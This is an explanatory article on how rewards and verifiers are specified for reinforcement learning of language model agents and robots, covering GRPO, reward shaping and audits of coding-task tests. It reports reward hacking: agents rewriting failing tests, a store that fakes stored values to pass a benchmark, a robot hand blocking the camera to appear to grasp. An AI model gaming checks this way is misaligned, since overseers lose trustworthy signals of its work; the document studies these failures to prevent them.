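# Reward specification and verification for training language model agents

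## How a reward trains a language model agent

A language model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it, for example, run code, edit files, query a database or click through a website. Its developers first train the model to imitate text, usually including worked examples of the behaviour they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checking procedure scores each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. This requires no demonstrations of how to do the task, but someone must decide what earns a high score and build the procedure that assigns it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that for coding agents this checking has become harder than producing the solutions.

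### One pass through the loop

For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that build training tasks for them. In one of their examples, an agent has to fix a bug. The training program draws a task, which consists of a prompt describing the bug and a code repository frozen at a commit where some tests fail. The agent gets a command line and an editor. The task, the tools, the data and the code that scores the attempt make up the *environment*. Usage varies, though, and Barber and Denain treat the task and its grader as separate from the environment.

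The agent then works in turns. It writes a message or issues a tool call, such as a command to run the tests, then reads the result the environment returns and acts again. The *policy* is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The training program samples from those probabilities, so two attempts at the same bug can go quite differently, and training depends on that variety. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, model this as a decision process that the agent can only partly observe. For example, a file the agent has not opened is part of the environment's state, but the agent can't see it. They also split the agent's actions into text, which doesn't change the outside world, and tool actions, which fetch information or change something.

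The attempt ends when the agent submits its work or reaches its step limit. The full record of observations, messages, tool calls and results is the *trajectory*. A *verifier* then scores the attempt. For the bug fix, the verifier is a program that runs the tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. For other tasks, it may be a second language model or a person. The optimiser uses the scores to update the policy, and the training program draws the next task.

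A reward that depends only on the final result is an *outcome reward*. A *process reward* goes to individual steps or stages, say for reproducing the bug before trying to fix it. The general form that Zhang and colleagues give allows both: one amount on completing the task, other amounts for progress at particular steps, zero everywhere else. Training then maximises the expected sum, with later rewards discounted. (Adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn goes by the name of reward shaping.)

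Even a very small verifier program can score an attempt wrongly. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 418 puzzle environments, each with its own verifier in code. One puzzle asks for the smallest sum along any route across a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The verifier looks for a whole number between two answer tags, computes the true minimum, and returns 1 if the two match. An agent that finds the right route but omits the tags scores 0, which is a *false negative*, a correct attempt that the verifier rejects. An agent that guesses the right number scores 1. Whether that is a *false positive*, a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts, depends on what the designers wanted to reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false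 positive.

### From scores to an update

A score of 1 for passing a task is informative if the policy almost always fails that task, but adds little if it nearly always passes. Optimisers therefore use an *advantage*, the reward minus an estimate of what the policy would normally get. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, gets this estimate from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. It runs the same task several times and uses the group's average score as the estimate.

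For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards within the group.

Suppose the agent attempts the bug fix eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. With an outcome reward, every token the policy wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so the update raises the probability of everything the agent did in the two passing attempts, useful or not, and lowers the probability of everything it did in the other six. Clipping keeps the change small by removing the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting from a reference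 copy of itself.

Other splits of the same eight attempts give different weights:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

With pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation also sets the strength of the whole update, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The update equals the standard deviation times a difference: the average direction that makes the passing attempts more likely, minus the average direction that makes the failing ones more likely. In the example, the two passes contribute 2 × 1.732/8 = 0.433 to the group average, and the six failures contribute 6 × 0.577/8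 = 0.433 with the opposite sign. Both equal the group's standard deviation.

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight pass. If the policy solves a task with probability p, the chance of a unanimous group of G attempts is p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 5% success rate, that chance is about 66% with eight attempts and about 4% with 64. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. Task builders also screen out tasks that are too hard. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128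 attempts, before a task was worth including.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether an attempt was correct. In an environment that lets the agent edit tests, one of the two passing attempts might fix the bug while the other rewrites the failing test until it passes. Both get +1.73. A third attempt that fixes the bug in a way the tests wrongly reject gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. If the attempt that rewrote the test is the only one of the eight accepted, it gets +2.65, the largest weight a single attempt can receive in a group of that size. As Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. How much harm the verifier's errors do depends above all on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

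Training produces too many attempts for people to catch such cases by eye. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. Fixed rules scored the resulting attempts, about 5.3 million in total.

### Goal, specification and verifier

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what the people responsible for a piece of software want, the requirements they wrote down, and the evaluator that accepts or rejects a program. The requirements approximate what those people want, and the evaluator approximates the requirements, so a wrong attempt can earn reward when either approximation fails. In one of the paper's cases, both fail at once.

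The task was to speed up a key-value store, a database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. The goal was for clients to get back what they stored, faster than before. The written specification for such a task covers things like the interface, the consistency rules and the performance target. Krentsel and colleagues admit that theirs did not say the store must keep the values clients give it, a requirement few people would think to write down. The verifier ran correctness tests and a benchmark whose values followed a predictable pattern. The agent delivered a program that regenerated the expected values on request instead of storing them. The program passed every correctness test and increased throughput sixfold.

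The two faults need separate repairs. Adding the missing sentence to the specification would leave the benchmark's values predictable, so a program could still pass without storing anything. Randomising the values would make the benchmark more realistic but leave the written requirement incomplete. Krentsel and colleagues assign the predictable values to a model of the deployment environment, meaning the assumptions under which the evaluator runs. In training, those assumptions help determine the reward. Only randomising the values alters the reward, because it changes the running verifier. A better sentence in the prompt may change how the agent behaves, but if the old benchmark still accepts the fake store, the update still reinforces it.

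A flawless verifier does not help if the specification is too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training in which a proof checker decides whether a program meets a formal specification. In one task, which was to compute the area of a farm, the specification exposed a helper function that already computed the required output. The model returned the helper and received full reward because the program satisfied the specification.

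A verifier can also penalize work that meets the specification. The Qwen Team reviewed coding tasks built automatically from changes to public repositories and found one whose entire instruction was "do-while loop". Its tests also required a bitwise AND operator and a compound assignment operator, which the instruction didn't mention, so a correct do-while loop alone would fail. In another task, the instruction described a package that would not import when an optional library was missing, but the tests checked unrelated physics calculations, so an agent could pass without fixing the bug.

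In *reward hacking*, the policy exploits these gaps, earning reward by satisfying the check while failing the task the check was meant to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as models converging on unintended solutions that bring a high reward. A false positive can also be an accident, and Krentsel and colleagues illustrate the difference with locks, which stop parallel parts of a program from interfering with one another. If a program contains a hidden timing bug that the tests happen to miss, its acceptance is an accident. But if the agent removes the locks to make the program run faster, and the test workload never exposes the resulting bug, it has hacked the reward, because the bad behaviour raised the score. Reinforcement learning can turn an accident into a hack, because it makes an accepted attempt more likely next time, whatever the reason it was accepted.

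### From human preferences to agents with tools

Early reinforcement learning on language models mostly took its reward from human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learned from these comparisons to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* describes a set-up in which prompts come from a dataset, there is no environment, and each response gets a single score, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this is a decision process with one step. The approach suits qualities like helpfulness that no program can check, but the score is only a learned estimate of human preference, and a policy trained hard enough against it can find answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

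The term *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe kept the existing objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its roughly 30,000 prompts covered school and competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Using the verifiable reward alone worked better than adding a reward model's score to it, which is some evidence that the learned score contributed noise.

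DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular two months later, although OpenAI had scaled it first with its o1 model, according to the short history in *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026). R1-Zero trained on two rules, one rewarding a correct final answer and the other rewarding reasoning placed between designated tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. For the full R1 model, it used preference-based rewards on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

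RLVR and GRPO are often used together, but either can be used without the other. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, and *Tulu 3* used PPO with verifiable rewards. Because the reward and the optimiser are separate choices, changing the optimiser does not fix a faulty reward check.

Agent tasks require tools, which mathematics problems do not, and a more elaborate environment. Labs now train agents on repositories, imitation websites, spreadsheets and office software. Barber and Denain heard typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and they cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing cost for training on each one, so a cheap task with a faulty check can waste more money on computing than it saved on the purchase. Agents' attempts are also much longer than answers to mathematics problems, and a single pass or fail at the end gives the optimiser little information about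 which actions mattered. Researchers have responded with process rewards on individual tool calls, but *Lean4AgenticRL* argues that such rewards mostly track low-level actions, overlook broader progress and may make training worse.

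## How rewards are set for physical control, and what changes for language agents

Rewards for intermediate steps, still disputed for language agents, are routine in robotics. A robot that is learning to walk usually gets a reward at every time step, many times a second. The training program takes a set of measurements, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

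An engineer chooses the measurements m and the weights w, with positive weights for what the robot should do and negative weights for what it should avoid. For walking, the measurements include speed, uprightness, motor effort and falls. For reaching, the main one is the distance from the hand to the target, and for grasping it may be the height of the object above the table. Most of this training happens in a physics simulator, where the program can look up their exact values.

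### One walking reward, term by term

Kosanovic, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a walking policy for the ROBOTIS OP3, a small humanoid robot. A person in a virtual-reality headset steers the robot and moves its arms, while the policy controls the legs. The policy has to walk at the speed the person commands and stay upright when the arms shift the robot's weight. Four terms add to its reward and twelve subtract from it:

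| Term | What the program measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | exp(−error), where the error is the gap between commanded and actual velocity | +2.0 |
| Turning speed | exp(−error/2) | +1.0 |
| Foot clearance | Foot height relative to 0.04 | +1.0 |
| Gait | Alternation between one-foot and two-foot support | +0.75 |
| Body lean | Horizontal part of gravity, seen from the body | −5.0 |
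| Foot tilt | The same, seen from the foot | −5.0 |
| Body rocking | Roll and pitch rates | −2.0 |
| Foot slip | Foot speed during ground contact | −2.0 |
| Joint limits | Joints past their maximum angle | −10.0 |
| Fall | Contact by the arms, body or head | −10.0 |
| Jerky commands | Change since the previous action | −0.15 |
| Large commands | Size of the action | −0.125 |
| Posture | Joint angles away from the default pose | −0.125 |
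| Joint torque | Motor effort | −0.002 |
| Joint speed | Speed of the joints | −0.002 |
| Joint acceleration | Acceleration of the joints | −0.000025 |

The exponential in the two speed terms equals 1 when the error is zero and shrinks as the error grows, so the robot gets partial credit for coming close.

The weights also determine what happens when two terms conflict. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 0.3 m/s. The walking-speed term gives 2.0 to a robot that matches the command and 2.0 × exp(−0.3) ≈ 1.48 to one that stands still, so walking earns only about 0.52 more per step. A lean of θ degrees subtracts 5.0 × sin θ, so leaning by six degrees while walking cancels that gain, even before the penalties for effort and slipping. An engineer who set the lean weight much higher could end up with a robot that stands still instead of walking.

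The large penalty on foot tilt offsets the effect of other penalties. When the arms shift the robot's weight only slightly, the policy tends to stay tilted, because moving its feet reduces its reward. Kosanovic and colleagues added the foot-tilt penalty to make the adjustment worthwhile. In simulation, the policy then stayed upright through abrupt changes of command. On the real robot, operators complained that it did not lift its feet high enough, although the reward includes a term for foot height.

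Other walking rewards are much shorter. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes one with four terms: walking speed (weight 1.2), turning speed (1.1), body rocking (−0.6) and squared joint torque (−0.000004). According to Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, humanoid rewards have often had more than 20 terms, which makes the weights hard to tune. They used fewer than ten and added a term only when training needed it. The robot learns to walk mainly from the speed terms, and penalties keep its feet from crossing and its torso from tipping. It also gets a small reward for every step it stays upright. An attempt ends as soon as any part other than a foot touches the ground, so the robot gets no more reward after a fall. The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay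 up longer, because penalizing every clumsy movement heavily at the start would discourage exploration.

### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Many of these terms are not part of the task. The operator does not care about joint acceleration itself, but the engineer includes it because it helps produce a usable gait. The risk of this kind of reward shaping is that the behaviour that earns the most under the new reward may not be the best under the old one.

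Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an added reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

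Suppose a robot arm repeatedly moves from 1.0 m to 0.5 m from its target and back again. If the reward gives 1 per metre of approach and ignores retreat, the arm receives 0.5 on every loop and can repeat the loop forever without touching the target. If the reward is instead the change in a potential equal to minus the distance, with γ = 1, moving in gives −0.5 − (−1.0) = +0.5 and moving out gives −1.0 − (−0.5) = −0.5, so each loop totals 0.

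Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, sets out the general proof. Write Q(s, a) for the highest total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. This equals the immediate reward R plus γ times the best Q available in the next state, on average. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

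where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. This is the same equation with the shaping reward added to R, and with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. The same shift applies to the value of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

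With γ = 1, the proof requires that every attempt eventually reach a final state and that this state have a potential of zero. A training program that stops the arm at a time limit breaks the second condition, so an arm that stops 0.5 m from the target keeps 0.5 more shaping reward than one that has gone back to 1.0 m.

Researchers had already run into the problem that this form prevents. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's simplified version gives a reward of −1 for each step, 100 at the goal and an extra 3 for a step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then give a total of (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so riding back and forth for long enough gives more reward than reaching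 the goal.

A potential works best when it is close to the total reward the agent can still expect from a state. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per move, and its moves succeed 80% of the time. Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward still to come. They also gave methods for building potentials from subgoals.

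*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests potential-based shaping on a running humanoid, reports that most successes in robotics relied on simpler shaping rewards, which lack this guarantee and can change the best policy. The guarantee covers only the best policy under the original reward, so if that reward is wrong, shaping preserves the error. Potential-based shaping would also have no effect under GRPO if the program added up the rewards and gave each attempt a single score. Every attempt at a task starts from the same state, so shaping would raise each total by the same constant, which disappears when the optimiser subtracts the group's mean.

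### The brick, the boat and the hand

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise, the arm learned nothing, because random movement almost never produces a stack. They then rewarded intermediate stages as well: 0.125 for having the fingers around the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a stack. With these rewards the arm learned only to grasp the brick. It learned the whole task only after they added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the brick approached its place on the other one.

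They found several failures. In one, the program computed the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the brick over. Under the rule, a raised brick counted as grasped, but flipping it presumably raised the chosen point without a grasp. In another, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. A potential would have removed the incentive to keep holding the brick, since with γ = 1 staying in the same state earns nothing, but it would not have corrected the reference point.

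Popov and colleagues also relied less on intermediate rewards by starting attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. The arm often began close to success, so it learned the task within a million steps with only the reward for a finished stack.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in a video game, CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a boat race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) classifies the target points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. A potential that measured progress along the course would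 have given the boat no reward for circling.

The third example came from an attempt to avoid writing rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that it isn't clear how to express "clean a table" or "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensors. They trained a reward model on people's answers about which of two video clips, each one or two seconds long, was better. OpenAI's post on the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 answers, which took a person less than an hour to give. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

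But people's answers depend on what they can see. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI solved this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The question they had to answer stayed the same.

### Language models that write the reward

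Since a reward for physical control is a short program, a language model can write it. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Eureka, published in 2024, as the first fully automatic system to do this in repeated rounds. The language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several candidate rewards. The system trains a policy on each candidate, and the model uses the training statistics to improve on the best one. The standard set-up has five rounds of 16 candidates, so finding one reward takes 80 training runs.

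Eureka rewrites the whole program each time, so a useful term can disappear between rounds. MLREF instead keeps a pool of named terms and builds each reward as a weighted sum of them. Each weight combines the language model's assessment of the term with the correlation between the term's value and the robot's performance during training. If a round produces nothing close to the best earlier result, the system returns to the previous pool. With about the same number of training runs as Eureka, MLREF had the highest average score on both groups of tasks that Liu and colleagues tested. On seven locomotion and control tasks, its normalised score was 3.29, against 2.63 for the best rival and 2.14 for Eureka. The margin on ten two-handed manipulation tasks was much smaller, 0.71 against Eureka's 0.66, and MLREF came first on only two of them. It still did poorly at stacking blocks, scoring 0.31,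 although this was more than twice Eureka's score.

These searches need a way to tell which candidate reward produced the best robot. MLREF relies on a performance measure that comes with each benchmark task, so someone has already defined success. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) addresses behaviours that users describe in words, such as making a four-legged robot trot. A robot can earn a high reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. Training statistics may not reveal this, so ROOT uses a video model to describe what is wrong with each trained robot's movement. It stores every attempt in a tree, which language models use to choose which earlier reward to revisit and what to change.

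On a simulated Unitree Go2 robot dog, ROOT scored 86.8% for trotting against Eureka's 79.6%, on a measure computed from the simulator's state. For the canter, a less regular gait, ROOT scored 70.5% and Eureka 0.8%. ROOT's trotting policy also kept the right diagonal rhythm on a real Go2. Removing the record of earlier attempts lowered ROOT's average accuracy on three tasks from 51% to 11%, and removing the video feedback as well lowered it to 2%.

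In ROOT, the video model helps to revise the reward but doesn't score each attempt during training. Other systems put a visual model into the reward itself. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe methods that reward a match between the camera image and a written description of the goal, that learn a reward from a visual model's preferences, or that learn one from demonstrations paired with instructions. These rewards can cover tasks for which nobody has written a formula, but they can also be wrong. In ROOT's final evaluation, a panel of three visual models, given views of the robot from three angles and facts computed from the simulator, scored a rival method's trotting 3.94 out of 5. The same robot scored 0% on the simulator's measure, which multiplies survival, speed tracking, foot coordination and smoothness.

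The simulator's measure was not fully reliable either. When an ant-like robot had to crawl sideways like a crab, people preferred ROOT's results to those of the rival methods taken together, although one rival scored clearly higher on foot contacts.

### Where language agents differ

An arm's distance from its target measures its progress, and a program can compute that distance at every step. Programming has no comparable measure. A repository that passes nine of its ten tests may need a one-character fix or a new design, and a necessary restructuring can break every test before it fixes any. One could still write a potential for a language agent, but it would have to estimate the chance of success, which is hard to do. This difficulty in measuring progress is the main reason language agents get rewards less often than physical control agents. Popov and colleagues' arm could receive a reward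 150 times in 7.5 seconds, while a coding agent often gets only one, at the end of the attempt.

Reading the state is often easier for language agents than for robots. A simulator reports the position of every brick, but a laboratory needs extra equipment to locate real ones. A coding agent's files, databases and test results are already digital, so a verifier can read them exactly, both in training and in real use. It is harder to decide whether they amount to what the user needed.

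Language agents can also take a much wider range of actions. The OP3's walking policy outputs 12 numbers, one for each leg joint, and the joints' limits restrict what it can do in each step. Much of the harm it could do to itself shows up in a few quantities, such as torque, slipping and falls, and the engineer can penalise each of them. An agent with a command line can run almost any program. It might delete a file, change a setting or send a message, and nobody can list all such side effects in advance and assign a penalty to each. Robots have the same problem once they leave an empty simulated floor. A reward for carrying a cup across a room doesn't penalise knocking over a lamp unless someone thought to include that.

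Simulation makes physical trials cheap. Seo and colleagues trained their walking policy in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card by running thousands of simulated robots at once. An engineer who notices a bad gait can change a weight in the reward and see the result the same morning, and systems like Eureka can use 80 training runs to search for one reward. Training on real robots is slower. Popov and colleagues calculated that their stacking task would take up to ten hours on 16 real arms working in parallel, and people would also have to maintain the arms. Training a language agent costs far more than training in simulation, so designers have fewer chances to correct a reward by trial and error.

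A language agent may also be able to alter the check itself, as when the coding agent in the earlier bug-fix example rewrites its tests. A simulated walking robot can affect its reward only by moving, because the program that computes the score runs outside the simulated world. Robots in simulation can still exploit a bad measurement, as the brick-flipping arm did, or mislead an observer, as the hand did.

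### Is control the easier case?

People often treat physical control as the easy case for reward design because physical quantities can be measured. Sadikoglu and colleagues agree for goals that a program can measure directly, such as reaching a position or holding a speed. Results for walking support this, as Seo and colleagues needed fewer than ten reward terms to train policies that worked on real humanoid robots of two different models.

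The advantage shrinks once the goal includes how the robot moves. Eureka's reward for cantering failed almost completely, although a canter has a definite order of footfalls. Manipulation is harder still, as MLREF's result on stacking blocks shows, even though "one block on top of another" is simple to define and the simulator tracks both blocks' positions.

For household work such as tidying or folding, rewards for physical control have little advantage over rewards for language tasks. A tidy room has no single correct arrangement, and what counts as tidy depends on who lives there. A robot rewarded for an empty floor could push everything under the bed. A program could reward towel folding by measuring the distance between matching corners, but a real robot would have to find those corners with a camera, and the cloth covers them as it folds. The engineer then needs a person or a visual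 model to judge the result, with the weaknesses that the hand and the trotting robot exposed. Fixing a bug in a repository with thorough tests is easier to reward, because the verifier can run the program and compare its output with the right answer.

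## Writing down what counts as success

Someone has to decide what the right answer is before an agent's work can be compared with it, and requests rarely settle that. "Refund the customer for the broken kettle" leaves open which order is meant, how much to pay back, whether the agent must check the customer's identity first, and what to do if the return period has ended. An experienced support worker fills these gaps from habit. In training, the reward determines which choices count as correct, so the designer has to settle these questions before writing any check.

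### Four parts of a specification

The specification starts with the required end state. For the kettle refund, the order's status must be "refunded", the amount must equal the price paid, and the support ticket must include the reason. Describing this result is better than listing the clicks that lead to it, because a list of clicks rules out correct routes that nobody thought of.

A definition of success should also cover effects that must not occur. For example, an agent could refund the kettle and also refund a second order. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment for customer-support agents, built at Uber, that checks for such effects. A program checks that no record has taken a forbidden value, and it compares the number of records at the start and end to detect any the agent had no reason to create. Another check compares the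 agent's factual claims with what its tools returned. When only the end state was rewarded, the agent misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the rewarded attempts. A sensible default is that nothing outside the required end state may change, apart from named exceptions.

The third part covers how the agent may reach the outcome. An agent that phones a company on someone's behalf can settle a billing dispute by calling outside business hours or skipping the bank's authentication, and the result looks the same as if it had followed the rules. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, aim to teach agents to follow such rules. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, writes them in two forms. One forbids a tool call when a condition holds (no refund to an account the customer didn't name), and the other forbids it unless a condition holds (no refund before an identity check). Some rules don't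 need to be handled separately. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, cancelling an ineligible reservation leaves the final database in the wrong state, so *NOMOS* (2026) already counts the violation as a task failure.

Finally, the specification says what the agent should do when it cannot complete the task. If the return period has ended, for example, the agent might succeed by leaving the order unchanged, explaining why, and passing the case to a person. If no such outcome counts as success, the agent can earn reward only by breaking a rule or faking the result.

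### When the instruction and the tests disagree

For coding tasks, the agent reads an instruction and the verifier runs tests that the agent cannot see. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a widely used coding benchmark, defines a valid task as one whose tests accept every solution that follows the instruction and reject all others.

A test that requires something unstated breaks the first half of this standard. One task, from the security scanner *vuls*, was to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two agents followed the instruction to use its folder name and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test expected "Sample" because the reference solution removes the ".app" ending, but the instruction didn't mention removing it. After Dan and colleagues added that detail, all five systems they compared solved the task, which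 no earlier configuration had done.

The second half fails when the tests omit a stated requirement. A task from *flipt*, a tool for switching software features on and off, required a new cache layer, but the tests covered only its error paths. A cache would pass even if its read function always reported that it found nothing and its write function did nothing.

Such mismatches are common because task builders usually take a reported issue from a public repository and use the tests that came with the fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write those tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. The audit estimated that about 30% of the original SWE-Bench Pro was broken.

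Human screening doesn't reliably catch the problem. Three engineers had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functions missing from the description. These percentages apply only to the re-examined tasks, not the whole benchmark. Some models passed such tests from memory. One task's tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't require. GPT-5.2 recalled it in its reasoning from a later release of the software, so a reward from those tests would reinforce the recall.

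### The SWE-Gym audit

The most detailed evidence about training tasks comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which audited a public collection called SWE-Gym. The audit covered the 2,265 tasks that remained after duplicates and unusable tasks were removed. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared each check in the tests for the fix with the written issue. They were not told how often any model had solved the task.

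If either model suspected that a check might reject correct work, a coding agent wrote a *witness*, a patch that follows the statement but differs from the reference fix in the suspect detail, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a witness that the model behind the witness considered a reasonable reading of the issue. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had tests that rejected correct work. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128.

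Running the tests proves that they reject the witness, but whether the witness is reasonable is a matter of opinion. Two of the researchers, working blind, both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 suspect checks, so the true share may be somewhat below 55%.

To repair a task, Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the issue and, with one exception, left the tests unchanged. In one task from *moto*, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the issue reported that removing a nonexistent permission raised no error. The hidden test also required an exact error message that the issue didn't give. After Zhang and colleagues added a sentence stating the message, the base model solved the task in seven of eight attempts, up from none. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 passed all the checks, which included a search for hints that gave away the solution and a fresh audit of the repaired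 task. They removed the tasks whose repairs failed, along with 471 that no change to the issue could fix.

They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on different sets of 512 tasks, three times per set, and measured the percentage of attempts that solved unseen tasks:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
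| Original tasks, with the never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

At matched difficulty, training on the audited tasks produced gains 2.4 and 2.7 points larger on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. The runs overlap on each benchmark, but when the two are averaged, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired statement, so this is mainly evidence for replacing faulty tasks with sound ones, and it remains unclear whether repairing faulty tasks is better than removing them.

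Replacing the tasks that the model never solves is a common filter and takes much less work, but it changes little, because a task on which every attempt fails contributes nothing to a GRPO update. The filter does remove mostly faulty tasks. Among the original tasks, 74% of the never-solved ones rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. But the harm comes from the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, which the filter keeps. They accounted for about a fifth of the groups that produced an update, with or without the filter.

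One of these tasks asked for a deprecation warning in the data library *pandas* without specifying the wording, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only that test, so the training update favoured guessing or remembering the wording over fixing the issue.

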